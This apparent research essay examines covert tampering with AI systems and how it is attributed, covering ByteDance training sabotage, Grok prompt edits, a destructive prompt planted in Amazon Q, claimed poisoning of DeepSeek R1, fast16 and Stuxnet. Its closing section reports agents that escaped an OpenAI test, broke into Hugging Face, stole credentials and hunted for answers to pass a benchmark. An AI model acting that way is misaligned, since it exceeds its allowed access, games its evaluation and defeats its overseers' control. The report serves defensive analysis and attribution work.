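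His former colleagues describe something far bigger. In their account, the sabotage began in March 2024, three months before the period in ByteDance's notice, and lasted until the end of July. It started with LlamaGen, an image-generation project that used no more than 100 GPUs, where he allegedly added noise to the weights of the component that processes text. It then moved to Goku. 虎嗅网 describes several of the alleged changes:

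- Altered code pushed the model towards larger errors instead of smaller ones.
- The size of each training step doubled while the logs went on showing normal values.
- The order of the training data, normally fixed so that engineers can replay a failed run, depended on the clock instead, so no failure could be reproduced.
- Very occasionally, one machine skipped its synchronisation with the others, which froze the whole job.

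If this is accurate, some of the changes served mainly to defeat an investigation. Someone who already suspected tampering could have caught them fairly easily. A hash comparison would reveal noise in a component with a trusted original, and two runs with identical settings should read their data in the same order. The team apparently spent those months looking for an ordinary fault.

The two accounts imply different evidence. Stopping a job five times would leave five interrupted jobs, while altering the training calculation would leave jobs that keep running and models that learn badly. Jiemian reported in October 2024, two years before the document appeared, that training was unstable, results were disappointing, and a technical team could not find the cause. That fits the colleagues' account better, though Jiemian may have got it from the same people. ByteDance's notice also covers two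 months rather than ten days.

Tian's statements have also changed. In November 2024, TechNode reported that he had repeatedly denied involvement. *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* (杨, 2026) quotes him as saying that he never told the company he had done nothing wrong, only that he was not the villain the rumours described.

None of this proves the longer list of accusations. 虎嗅网 counts five named witnesses and 凤凰网 counts three. 凤凰网 found that its three had all worked at ByteDance and that two were joint first authors of the Goku paper. They were therefore in a position to know, but the original logs are not public. Both sides also have something at stake, because Tian has just raised nearly $30 million for a new company and the document ends with a call for investors to check his record. A ruling on breach of contract may not settle how many training runs he spoiled.

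The document also accuses Tian of a kind of model swap. He allegedly gave colleagues PixArt, a model anyone could download, to test as the product of his own project, and had a word added to every request so that nobody who tried the same request on PixArt would recognise the pictures. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to this accusation when 凤凰网 published. If anyone kept the files, comparing them with the public release could probably settle it.

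星島頭條's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) describes what prosecutors call Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model. In September 2024, an engineer surnamed Wang used an old login to delete another department's files. The deletion removed 89 terabytes of training material and models before maintenance staff stopped it 17 hours later. Wang said he had thought the data was no longer needed, but prosecutors used his messages to an outside contact to show that he wanted the storage space for that person's model. He received a sentence of five years and ten months in prison, which a higher court upheld.

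The compensation in Wang's case was 204,000 yuan, less than half of what the court awarded ByteDance. The difference is probably due in part to how hard each loss was to prove. A company can count missing files, but to prove that its model learned badly for months, it has to show how well the model would otherwise have learned.

### Grok's system prompt

In both Grok cases, someone at xAI edited the system prompt.

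In February 2025, less than a week after Grok 3's release, users asked it who spread the most misinformation on X. In its displayed reasoning, they found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone and that the company had reversed it. He did not name the employee but said that the person had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture.

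On 14 May 2025, Grok's account on X began answering questions about baseball and other unrelated subjects with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Users noticed within hours. The next day, xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on the 14th and made an unauthorised change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

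xAI did not say who had changed the prompt. Its own statement is the only public evidence that an employee acted without authorisation, and many people doubted it because Musk, who owns the company, had often made similar claims about South Africa. That resemblance is weak evidence about who was responsible, because it would fit an order from Musk, an employee trying to please him or an employee trying to embarrass him. xAI's records of who edited the prompt and who approved the edit could narrow this down, but outsiders have not seen them.

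Jennifer Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told the Associated Press that someone seemed to have hard-coded the answer and mistakenly made it appear far too often. If the instruction had worked only when users asked about South Africa, it might have run for weeks, and critics would have argued about bias rather than tampering.

Two months later, Grok praised Hitler in public, and this time xAI blamed a faulty update, live for 16 hours, to the software around the model. Within half a year, the company had given three explanations for odd political behaviour in the same product: an employee acting without permission, an unnamed person evading review, and a technical error. All three may be true. Publishing the prompts helps a little because outsiders can see the approved version, but they can't confirm that it is the one running.

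### The planted prompt in Amazon's coding assistant

Amazon Q is a coding assistant that programmers can install as an extension to their editor. In July 2025, an outsider added a prompt to the extension's public source code that directed the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The change could have harmed users even though the underlying model was unaltered.

The outsider got in through Amazon's automated build system. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, later explained that a credential in that system had wider permissions than it needed, which let the attacker commit code directly to the project. The attacker added the malicious code on 13 July, and Amazon released it to customers in an official version on 17 July, so a hash check would not have exposed it.

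Security researchers alerted AWS on 23 July, ten days after the commit and six after the release. The same day, the news site 404 Media published an account from the person who claimed responsibility. AWS then revoked the credential, withdrew the version and issued a clean one. The extension had been installed more than 900,000 times across all its versions, but AWS said that no customer resources were affected.

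No one has publicly identified the attacker. The evidence consists of a GitHub account and messages from someone claiming responsibility to a journalist, who could check them against the code. AWS attributed the lack of damage to a syntax error that kept the code from running. The claimant said that the prompt was deliberately defective and meant as a warning about Amazon's security. Some users reported that the code ran on their machines but did no harm. An investigator could determine whether the code was able to run by testing the withdrawn version on an isolated machine, but not whether the fault was deliberate.

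Whatever the intention, this person put destructive instructions into an official Amazon release and then told the press. An intruder who wanted to keep their access would not have done either of these things.

### Did planted text reach DeepSeek R1?

Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity attacks are "already happening in the wild". Their first example is DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model from China. They say that in 2025 Pliny the Liberator, a security researcher known for writing jailbreaks, placed malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training, and that this let users bypass the model's safeguards. If they are right, this would be the first known case of an outsider poisoning a major model through the open web.

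The evidence for this is weak. The IAPS report's source is a post that Pliny wrote with Marco Figueroa, another security researcher, so the person who claims to have altered the model is also the main witness that it worked. The date is also a problem. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 and its underlying model the previous month, so any text that influenced the original R1 must have been online in 2024. The year in the report can refer only to the discovery, unless the report is about a later version of R1.

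DeepSeek published R1's weights but not its training data, so nobody outside the company can confirm that the repositories were in the training set. Even if they were, other copies of the same jailbreaks were circulating online. R1 was also easy to jailbreak. Cisco's security researchers reported in January 2025 that they had used an automated method to get it to comply with all 50 harmful requests they took from a standard test. Because R1's safeguards were so weak, another way past them is poor evidence of a backdoor.

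Because R1's weights are public, anyone can test the claim without DeepSeek's help. The tester would run the model on a machine with no internet connection, so that it could not look the text up, and measure how often it complies with requests that include the planted phrase, a similar made-up phrase or no phrase. If only the planted phrase raised compliance from 10% to 95%, a few dozen requests would be enough to detect the effect. If R1 already complied 90% of the time and the phrase raised this to 95%, reliable detection would take more than 400 requests in each condition.

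Even a clear positive result would not establish the cause. Grok 4's apparent reaction to Pliny's name suggests that a model can acquire such a weakness from a writer's ordinary posts without anyone planning it. The claim about R1 is plausible, especially given Souly and colleagues' experiments, but it should count as an unconfirmed report rather than a documented attack.

### Altered configuration files for Claude Code

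In 2026 Google said that a suspected North Korean group had altered victims' configuration files for Claude Code. This is the closest public case to one state's operatives changing AI systems abroad.

Changing these files requires write access to the user's computer or to a project the user opens, so the change generally follows a more conventional intrusion. Anthropic would find nothing wrong with its model, because the model itself has not been altered. A victim who reinstalled the agent but kept the old settings might also keep the alteration.

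Tampering with these files is easier to investigate than altered weights because the files are short and readable, and a victim who keeps them under version control can see which lines changed and when. The agent's command history may show what it did afterwards. These records can establish that someone tampered with the files, but linking the tampering to North Korea requires evidence from the rest of the intrusion, such as the malware and servers involved. Anyone repeating the claim should keep Google's word "suspected".

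### No confirmed case of a state altering another state's model

There is no confirmed public case of a state altering the weights or training of another state's AI model. Google's claim concerns configuration files, and its attribution is tentative. OpenAI traced the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face to its own agents. States have sabotaged industrial machinery and scientific software, but those targets were not AI models.

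One explanation for the absence of attacks is that states have had little reason to attempt them. Banerjee and Aarne point out that earlier state sabotage targeted weapons programmes (Stuxnet) or critical infrastructure (the Triton malware). But AI's military role is growing fast. They cite figures showing that the potential value of the US Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. An absence of attacks in 2023 would therefore be weak evidence that there are none in 2026.

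Some cases may also have gone unreported. ByteDance knew about the sabotage at the end of July 2024 but acknowledged it only in October, after rumours had spread. Prosecutors publicised Wang's deletion nearly two years after it happened. In both cases the culprit was an employee and no state secrets were involved. A ministry that found that a foreign intelligence service had tampered with its models would have more reasons to keep quiet, such as wanting to watch the intruder or hide how it had discovered the tampering.

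States could have covertly changed foreign AI systems without any case becoming public. Suppose, using invented numbers, that victims notice 20% of such changes, recognise half of those as deliberate, trace 30% of the deliberate ones to a state and publicise 30% of those findings. The public would then hear about 0.9% of cases, and if there had been ten, the chance of hearing about none would be about 91%. If victims instead detected, traced and publicised half of all cases, ten attacks would almost certainly have produced at least one public report. Nobody knows which guesses are closer to the truth, so the lack of reports rules out little beyond frequent, blatant sabotage.

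### How the known cases came to light

| Case | What someone changed | How it came to light | What points to the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 2024 | Training code | Failing jobs, then a chance discovery on one machine | Login records, files in his directory, a partial admission |
| Grok, February 2025 | System prompt | Users saw the instruction in the model's displayed reasoning | A statement from an xAI founder |
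| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | Off-topic political replies in public | xAI's statement, which names nobody |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Prompt and code in the extension | Outside researchers, and the attacker's own publicity | A GitHub account and an anonymous claim |
| DeepSeek R1 (unconfirmed) | Training data | The person who says he planted the text announced it | His own claim |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Users' configuration files | Google's security reporting | Google's tentative attribution |

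Visible misbehaviour exposed the sabotage at ByteDance and both changes to Grok. In the Amazon Q and DeepSeek R1 cases, the person responsible, or someone claiming to be, drew attention to the change. Only the Claude Code case appears to have been discovered through security work aimed at finding intruders, and Google, not the victims, reported it. There is no public record of an operator catching any of the six changes through a routine check of hashes, checkpoints or prompts.

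The known cases are a skewed sample because clumsy changes are easier to notice than subtle ones. Suppose that out of 100 unauthorised changes, 20 are clumsy and 80 are subtle, and that people notice 80% of the clumsy ones but only 5% of the subtle ones. The public record would then contain 16 clumsy changes and 4 subtle ones, and a reader would conclude that four in five attackers are careless when only one in five is. The real proportions are unknown, but the record will overrepresent clumsy changes as long as most discoveries depend on someone noticing odd behaviour.

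The same bias will make insiders over-represented among identified culprits, even if outsiders are just as active. An employer can search an employee's directory and question him, as ByteDance did, but it can't do that to a foreign intelligence officer. An investigator who starts from the published cases will tend to look for a disgruntled employee and a change that makes the model visibly worse.

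If his former colleagues are right, Tian's sabotage was the subtlest of the six cases. The team found the altered code by luck, even though it had months of faults to study and full access to its own machines.

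## State sabotage of computation: fast16 and Stuxnet

Tian's former colleagues say his sabotage at ByteDance lasted about five months before they found it. The malware fast16, which falsified the results of engineering software, went more than 20 years without a public explanation. Stuxnet, which is better known, damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium-enrichment plant. Both predate modern AI, but they show what a covert change to another country's computing can look like when its makers want it to last.

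### How fast16 changed a calculation

SentinelLABS, the research team at the US security company SentinelOne, published the first public analysis, *fast16* (2026), in April and updated it in May. It describes two main parts, a carrier program and a driver. The carrier copies itself from one Windows computer to the next and installs the driver, which runs with the operating system's own privileges. When someone opens an engineering program, the driver changes some of the program's instructions as they load from disk into memory.

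The program's file on disk stays as the manufacturer shipped it, so its hash would still match, as in Eclypsium's attack on a model in memory. However, the driver would still be on the disk, where a search could find it.

The driver alters only programs built with Intel's compiler, and only where their code matches one of 101 instruction patterns. Most of its changes redirect the program, but one inserts a block of arithmetic that rescales the numbers in three internal lists. The simulation still runs to the end and plots its graphs.

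SentinelOne describes the resulting errors as small but systematic. *Fast16*, a follow-up published in May 2026 by Symantec, another US security company, found that they could be large. In some conditions the malware cut a result to a tenth of its true value or less, though some versions phased the cut in gradually. Symantec thinks an expert might have noticed, because the malware altered single values without adjusting others that should have changed with them.

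### Why a second computer would agree

An engineer who doubts a result will probably run the same job on another machine. SentinelOne points out that this check would have defeated fast16 if the carrier had not been able to spread. If every computer in the facility has the driver, they all give the same wrong result.

That only works if the malware reaches almost every machine. Suppose it is on 90% of them and engineers rerun a falsified job on machines picked at random. Each rerun has a 10% chance of landing on a clean machine, so the chance of at least one mismatch in 20 reruns is about 88%. With the malware on 99% of machines, the chance falls to about 18%.

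Unless its operators forced the installation, the carrier did not install itself on any computer that had one of 18 security products. Such a computer would have kept giving correct results, and comparing them with an infected computer's results could have exposed the sabotage. The developers apparently preferred that risk to the risk of a security product detecting the carrier.

Even an engineer who got two different answers might have blamed the software. Symantec found that fast16 had separate rules for up to ten builds of the programs it targeted, and that its developers seem to have added support for one older build after a newer one. The engineers may have gone back to an earlier version when their results looked wrong, and the developers may then have added support for it. Symantec calls this evidence anecdotal. If this explanation is right, someone was telling the developers which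 version the engineers were using.

### The programs it was looking for

SentinelOne searched a large collection of software from the period for the driver's patterns and found fewer than ten files that matched two or more. The strongest matches were LS-DYNA 970, an American program that simulates crashes and explosions; PKPM, a Chinese program for designing buildings; and MOHID, a Portuguese model of water flow. In an independent analysis from the same month, *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, Reversemode considered LS-DYNA a likely target but had no solid evidence for it and could not identify the physical process in the simulation.

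Symantec confirmed that fast16 targeted LS-DYNA and also identified AUTODYN, a similar program, as a target. The tampering begins only in full-scale simulations of high explosives, and Symantec concludes that fast16's developers were almost certainly trying to disrupt nuclear weapons research. Symantec did not confirm PKPM or MOHID as targets. Some of the patterns may belong to other programs, but the early fear that fast16 was meant to weaken bridges and dams now has little support.

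It's less clear what the saboteurs wanted the engineers to believe. *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, by the journalist Kim Zetter, draws on interviews with Symantec's researchers and reports that the false data made successful simulations look like failures. Symantec's write-up leaves open whether the engineers saw a false failure, a false success or just puzzling numbers. Engineers misled by a false failure would waste months, but a false success could lead them to build a weapon that doesn't work. David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, told Zetter he doubts that the faulty results were ever used in real hardware.

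### Twenty years to an explanation

The compile dates in fast16's files run from June to 30 August 2005. SentinelOne published its analysis nearly 20 years and eight months later. Malware developers can falsify compile dates, but these are consistent with the driver, which targets mid-2000s software and does not run on Windows 7 or later.

Important evidence was public for almost half of that time. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked tools belonging to the US National Security Agency (NSA). They included a list of drivers that NSA operators might find on a computer they had broken into, with advice such as pulling back. Unlike the other entries, the one for fast16 said "Nothing to see here – carry on".

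Someone also uploaded the malware to VirusTotal, a site that runs suspicious files through many antivirus scanners. Zetter dates the upload to October 2017, while the Chinese security firm Antiy dates it to 2016. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne found the sample in 2019 but couldn't work out what it was for. According to NPR's *Can computer hackers get inside your mind?*, his colleague Vitaly Kamluk reverse-engineered it in about two weeks in 2026 and had AI models check his work. Even then, only one of VirusTotal's scanners flagged the carrier, and with low confidence.

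Researchers connected the file to the leaked list through a file path accidentally left in the carrier when it was compiled. The path named a driver project called fast16. Without it, they might have taken much longer to make the connection.

### The evidence on authorship

The leaked list is the strongest clue to who built fast16. It shows that someone at the NSA knew of fast16 and wanted operators to leave it alone, which fits either an American tool or an ally's.

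The technical traits are weaker evidence. SentinelOne found version-control markers that Unix programmers used in the 1970s and 1980s and that are rare in Windows code from 2005. It infers that the developers were experienced engineers from older, high-security environments, often associated with government or military work. But programmers keep their habits when they change jobs, and the markers could also have come from borrowed code. The knowledge of nuclear physics is stronger evidence, because few organisations could combine it with this kind of programming.

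The presumed target further narrows the list of suspects. Albright says that the timing, the access required and the focus on uranium point to Iran, where published research shows that scientists used both programs. He does not exclude North Korea or Syria. If the target was Iran, the United States and Israel had an obvious motive, but other governments that opposed its nuclear programme may have had one too.

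SentinelOne calls fast16 state-level work but declines to name a state. On the same evidence, Zetter thinks its developers probably worked for the United States, Israel or another ally, and the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, judges it "probably US in origin". When NPR asked, the NSA and the CIA said they had nothing to offer, and the Israeli military did not reply. These responses are not an admission, since an agency might well respond the same way about a tool it had never seen. The evidence suggests that fast16 came from the United States or an ally but does not prove it, and a careful developer could have planted some of the clues as a false flag.

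### Antiy's reply

Within days, Antiy published *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, which praises SentinelOne's technical work and attacks its motives. SentinelOne had released its findings when talks with Iran were close to collapse and a renewed war looked possible. In Antiy's view, the release showed America's adversaries that the United States had been able to sabotage them undetected for longer than they knew. Antiy treats American authorship as a fact and faults SentinelOne for not judging whether the operation was legal. It attributes SentinelOne's refusal to name a state partly to commercial interest, because a firm with customers in many countries benefits from looking neutral.

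Antiy is right about the dates. The two projects were roughly contemporary, since Stuxnet's makers registered internet domains for controlling it in November 2005, according to Zetter. SentinelOne's headline puts fast16 five years before Stuxnet because it compares the year fast16 was compiled with the year the public learned of Stuxnet.

The charge of psychological warfare is harder to assess. Guerrero-Saade told NPR that he had contacted American and Israeli intelligence before publishing and received no pushback. Antiy could reasonably take that as a sign of a close relationship, but a researcher might also make contact to avoid exposing a live operation, and an agency's lack of objection does not mean it requested anything. The timing also has an ordinary explanation, since SentinelOne presented the work at Black Hat Asia, a security conference in Singapore.

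Antiy published its account before Symantec's analysis and treated all three programs, including the Chinese one, as established targets, though SentinelOne had named them only as candidates. Antiy also wrote that the errors often lay beyond the fifth or sixth significant digit, which Symantec's findings contradict. A reader in Beijing who relied on this account would conclude that the United States had secretly weakened Chinese buildings, when the only basis for that claim is a partial pattern match.

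### Stuxnet and the Siberian pipeline

Stuxnet hid by recording the plant's normal readings and showing them to operators while the centrifuges sped up and slowed down. Zetter writes that its makers wanted the damage to build up gradually so that engineers could not pin down the cause. She reports that a Dutch agent installed it in the autumn of 2007 and that it went undetected for three years.

Iran's engineers did not detect Stuxnet. It spread to computers outside Natanz and made some of them crash, and VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian security firm, identified it in June 2010. Fast16 spreads more selectively. Symantec found that it checks whether a machine is on the local network before copying itself there. Journalists have reported in detail that the United States and Israel built Stuxnet, but neither government has officially acknowledged it. After more than 15 years of study, the public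 case against them still depends on leaks and unnamed officials as well as the code.

Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, wrote in a 2004 memoir that the CIA had let the Soviet Union steal doctored control software, which then caused an enormous explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982. People often cite this as the first cyberattack. A retired KGB officer from the region replied that there was an explosion that year but that bad construction caused it. Nobody has produced the software, and the story rests largely on Reed's word. It deserves much less confidence than the fast16 case, in which researchers have the code but no proof that it did any damage.

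### Why states choose small, deniable errors

Every large project suffers from faulty equipment, delays and quarrels. *Sand in the gears* (Rovner, Cormac and Maschmeyer, 2025) defines sabotage as using such friction as a weapon to make a system perform worse from the inside. Nuclear programmes are attractive targets because most countries that start one fail to build a bomb even without interference. A saboteur only has to make a difficult job somewhat harder, and the engineers will probably look for the fault in their own work first.

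Deniability also lowers the risk of retaliation, because a victim who can't tell whether anyone is responsible has nobody to retaliate against. The search for a cause can do further harm. Rovner and colleagues describe how coworkers begin to doubt one another's competence and loyalty. An engineer at a secret weapons laboratory whose simulations kept failing might have had reason to fear his superiors.

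Secrecy also limits what sabotage can achieve, because an operation large enough to matter is likely to be noticed early. A smaller one may accomplish little even if it stays hidden. Rovner and colleagues conclude that sabotage works best in support of other measures, such as sanctions or diplomacy.

The effect of sabotage like Stuxnet is hard to measure. Stuxnet reportedly destroyed about a fifth of Iran's centrifuges, according to NPR, yet Rovner and colleagues note that Iran's total output of enriched uranium rose during the attack. Output might have risen faster without it. There are no figures for fast16. Guerrero-Saade is sure that someone deployed it, but nobody outside the target knows whether it delayed the engineers by a week or several years.

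### How far the comparison with AI goes

Fast16 resembles a backdoor in an AI model in several ways. People relied on the infected program's output because they couldn't do the calculation themselves, and the program didn't crash. The tampering also had a narrow trigger, so an engineer who tested an infected copy of LS-DYNA by simulating a car crash would have got the right answer.

Checking an AI model against a second copy fails for a similar reason, and an attacker can defeat this check more easily. The makers of fast16 had to write a program that carried the same error to every computer in a facility, whereas an AI publisher already gives every customer the same weights. Banerjee proposes checking against another company's model, which is better unless both companies trained on the same poisoned pages.

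Engineering simulations have an answer to compare against, which language models often lack. Two clean computers that run the same simulation should produce nearly identical numbers, so a large gap between machines is evidence of a fault or tampering. A language model may word its answer differently each time, and many questions a ministry would ask it, such as how likely a neighbour is to attack, have no agreed answer. An investigator would have to collect many answers and show that they had shifted as a group.

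The more serious difference is that poisoned training data may leave less evidence than fast16 did. Two decades later, researchers could read the rules in fast16's driver, a file of about 44 kilobytes, match them against old software and work out its purpose. They also had compile dates, version markers and the forgotten file path. A model trained on poisoned data may contain no separate program, list of rules or date. If the developer had deleted the training data, researchers who examined the model 20 years later might be able to show that it behaved strangely on one subject, but probably not whether anyone had intended it.

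## How cyber incidents are attributed, and how attribution goes wrong

SentinelOne and Symantec worked out what fast16 did from its code, but they could not tell from the code who had ordered the attack. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) argue that investigators gradually reduce uncertainty about who is responsible, and governments decide when they are sure enough to act. This differs from the common view that attribution either succeeds or fails completely. Egloff writes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that states have become better at attribution and, contrary to conventional wisdom, have traced much of the significant activity to its source.

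### How, what, who and why

Rid and Buchanan divide attribution into three levels. At the technical level, investigators ask how the attack worked, including how the intruder got in, what code ran and which machines controlled it. At the operational level, they ask how much preparation and inside knowledge the attack took, whether an employee helped, and whether other incidents belong to the same campaign. At the strategic level, they ask who was responsible and why.

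Attribution usually becomes less certain as it moves from how an intruder got in, to how they prepared, to who ordered the intrusion and why, because there is less evidence at each step. A log can show which password an intruder used, but not the motive. Investigators should therefore state their confidence in each conclusion separately. If a ministry discovers that someone has replaced its model, investigators might have high confidence that the intruder used an administrator's password, moderate confidence that the intruder had studied the ministry's release process, and low confidence that a neighbouring state ordered it. The headline "neighbour sabotages ministry's AI" would report only the conclusion with the weakest support.

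An investigation can also start with a political crisis that leads someone to look for an intrusion. That can save time, but it can bias the result. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who discover that a few Saudi Shia activists carried out the 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco. The investigators might assume that Iran had directed the activists, even if the evidence did not support that.

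Rid and Buchanan also argue that governments put more effort into attribution when the damage is greater, and that an incident with no obvious damage may never be fully investigated. This is a problem when someone covertly changes an AI system, because the attacker is trying to avoid obvious damage. By the time the harm is large enough to justify an expensive inquiry, much of the evidence may be gone.

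### What an impostor can copy

Language is among the easier clues to fake. Careto, a spying program that Kaspersky exposed in 2014, contained Spanish slang, and its developers had worked on computers with Spanish settings. Kaspersky's researchers thought a non-native speaker would be very unlikely to use that slang, but a careful impostor could have asked a native speaker.

When the United States indicted five Chinese military officers in 2014, prosecutors pointed out that the hackers' servers were active during business hours in Shanghai and went quiet at lunch, overnight and at weekends. Anyone can fake such a pattern by running their servers on another city's schedule, but Rid and Buchanan say that investigators widely use these patterns to corroborate what they already suspect.

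Shared code is good evidence that two programs have the same source only while that code stays private. Researchers were reasonably certain that the people who wrote Stuxnet also wrote the spying program Duqu, because the two programs shared important modules and the code was not widely available. But after the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's tools, anyone could use them.

Evidence from outside the attacked network is harder for an impostor to fake. Intelligence services call the range of sources they can use the "aperture". In Moonlight Maze, a spying campaign against the Pentagon, NASA and American universities that came to light in 1998, investigators began with forensic data from the victims. They later added intercepted communications, human sources and past overhead photographs, which they checked for new communications equipment on suspect buildings. Together, these sources let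 them attribute the campaign to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. An impostor would have had to fake several kinds of evidence at once, including some it did not know was being collected.

Control of infrastructure is evidence of intermediate strength. A server that an attacker owns or rents may lead investigators to a payment, a registration or a physical address, but a hijacked computer leads them only to another victim. Even long-term control of a server is not conclusive. In 2019 British and American agencies reported that Turla, a Russian group, had taken over an Iranian group's tools and servers and used them for its own spying.

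The strongest evidence for attributing a cyber incident tends to be the kind that only states can collect and that they are least willing to publish, so outsiders see the evidence that is easier to fake.

### A forged fingerprint at the Winter Olympics

In February 2018, malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Kaspersky's Securelist article *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* cites media reports that the malware shut down display monitors and Wi-Fi and took the Games' website offline, so visitors could not print their tickets.

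Recorded Future's *False Flags From Olympic Destroyer* describes how the company's researchers found that the malware shared code with Lazarus, a North Korean group, and with Chinese groups. North Korea seemed a natural suspect because its rival South Korea was hosting the Games, although North Korean athletes were taking part. The mixture of North Korean and Chinese code made the company's lead analyst suspect a false flag. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed*, published on 14 February 2018, concluded that the similarities had produced many leads but no conclusive attribution.

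Kaspersky then found that a routine for deleting files resembled one from Bluenoroff, a branch of Lazarus, but Securelist called that no more than a weak link. A match between Rich headers looked like much better evidence. A Rich header is a small record that Microsoft's development tools leave inside a program, listing the tools that built it. The header in the part of Olympic Destroyer that wiped files exactly matched one from Bluenoroff. Unrelated projects would rarely have identical headers, so researchers sometimes treat the header as a fingerprint.

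Security Affairs reports that other evidence did not fit Lazarus. When Kaspersky compared the header with the rest of the program, the two did not match. Securelist concluded that someone had copied the header from Bluenoroff's malware to make the new program look like Lazarus's work. A second version of the wiper, uploaded from France on 9 February, the day of the opening ceremony, supported that conclusion.

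The forgery failed because the rest of the file showed that the wiper had not been built with the tools listed in the header. A more careful forger could have avoided this mismatch by using those tools. Investigators who find an exact match should therefore ask how difficult it would have been to plant, as well as how unlikely it is to occur by chance. The match with Bluenoroff's malware was extremely unlikely to be a coincidence, but it was fairly easy to plant because anyone with a sample of that malware could copy the header.

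Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag*, from March 2018, still called the attribution an open question. It noted that the attackers had used a privacy service and a hosting company that both accepted Bitcoin, and that Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group, had similar habits. In October 2020, more than two and a half years after the attack, the US Justice Department charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over a series of attacks that included this one. Researchers usually associate those officers' unit with a different group, Sandworm. If the charges are right, the resemblance to Sofacy pointed to the right agency but the wrong unit. No court has tested the evidence at trial.

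The false flag could be useful even if it was exposed later, because the public evidence pointed to the wrong country during the first days, when a government might have felt pressure to respond.

### The person called Jia Tan

XZ Utils is a free compression tool that most Linux systems include. In early 2024, two releases contained a backdoor that could have let its owner take control of affected machines. A Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, discovered it that March while investigating why logins had become about half a second slower.

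The code came from a user called Jia Tan, who, according to The Intercept (2024), had contributed to the project since at least late 2021 and gained the developers' trust. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* describes how this happened. In February 2022, Lasse Collin, who maintained the tool largely alone, accepted the first change with Jia Tan recorded as its author. In April, someone using the name Jigar Kumar began to complain that the project was neglecting Jia Tan's patches, though Collin had already accepted four of them. In May, someone using the name Dennis Ens asked whether anyone was maintaining a related project. Collin apologised for being slow, saying that his resources were limited and that Jia Tan might get a bigger role.

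By the end of June, Collin was describing Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer. BTW Media adds that Jia Tan was merging changes directly by December 2022 and built an official release in March 2023. It treats the messages and their dates as facts, but the claim that Kumar and Ens were fake personas working with Jia Tan as a supported, unconfirmed inference. The records do not establish Jia Tan's real identity, location, employer or motive.

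Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, searched the project's history for clues. Most of Jia Tan's changes carry the time zone used in China, while a few carry an Eastern European one. Perhaps Jia Tan lived in Eastern Europe and sometimes forgot to change the time zone, or perhaps he wanted investigators to think so. The contributor's own computer supplies the time zone, as it does the author's name, so the history alone can't show which explanation is right. In March 2026, Sean (2026), in *The XZ Backdoor*, still called the attacker an unknown hacker or group.

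Every patch and e-mail is online, but Jia Tan wrote or chose nearly everything in this public record that bears on identity. Private companies hold the records that could identify a person, such as login addresses for the e-mail and code-hosting accounts. Those records have not led to a public identification.

The backdoor took about two and a half years of patient work, which suggests that somebody paid for it. That makes a state a reasonable suspect but does not indicate which one. This is technically one of the best-documented backdoors ever found, but there is almost no evidence at the strategic level.

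### What Hugging Face could not see

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. Because many organisations download models from Hugging Face, the intruder might have been able to alter models used around the world. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

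Hugging Face could reconstruct much of what the intruder did but could not identify the intruder. Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers* quotes the company as saying it did not know whether the agents ran on a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or on an unrestricted model that anyone could download. Either possibility would have suggested a human attacker who had chosen a suitable tool.

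The actual explanation was that OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment while the company was testing their hacking skills on an exercise called ExploitGym, with some safeguards switched off. According to its technical report, OpenAI did not yet know this on 17 July, when it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged odd activity on OpenAI's own systems, but at first the activity had no apparent connection with the breach.

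On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and told Hugging Face. Three things then matched:

- Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials after discovering that an attacker had taken them.
- The network name of an OpenAI server had turned up in Hugging Face's investigation.
- Both companies had found the same account at the other company, where the agents kept stolen material.

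This is strong evidence because each company had collected its part separately. The server name alone would have been much weaker evidence, because it would also have fitted an intruder who had broken into OpenAI and was working from its machines, or someone trying to frame the company. OpenAI could rule these out because it had records of its own tests. It disclosed the connection on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement.

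The motive was also hard to judge from outside. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents were looking for answers that would help them pass ExploitGym, but they had taken credentials and private code, as a spy preparing a supply-chain attack might. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation noticed that the agent seemed to be exploring what it could do rather than trying to break things. But only OpenAI had access to the task it had set, the agents' reasoning and the messages they had exchanged on its internal server.

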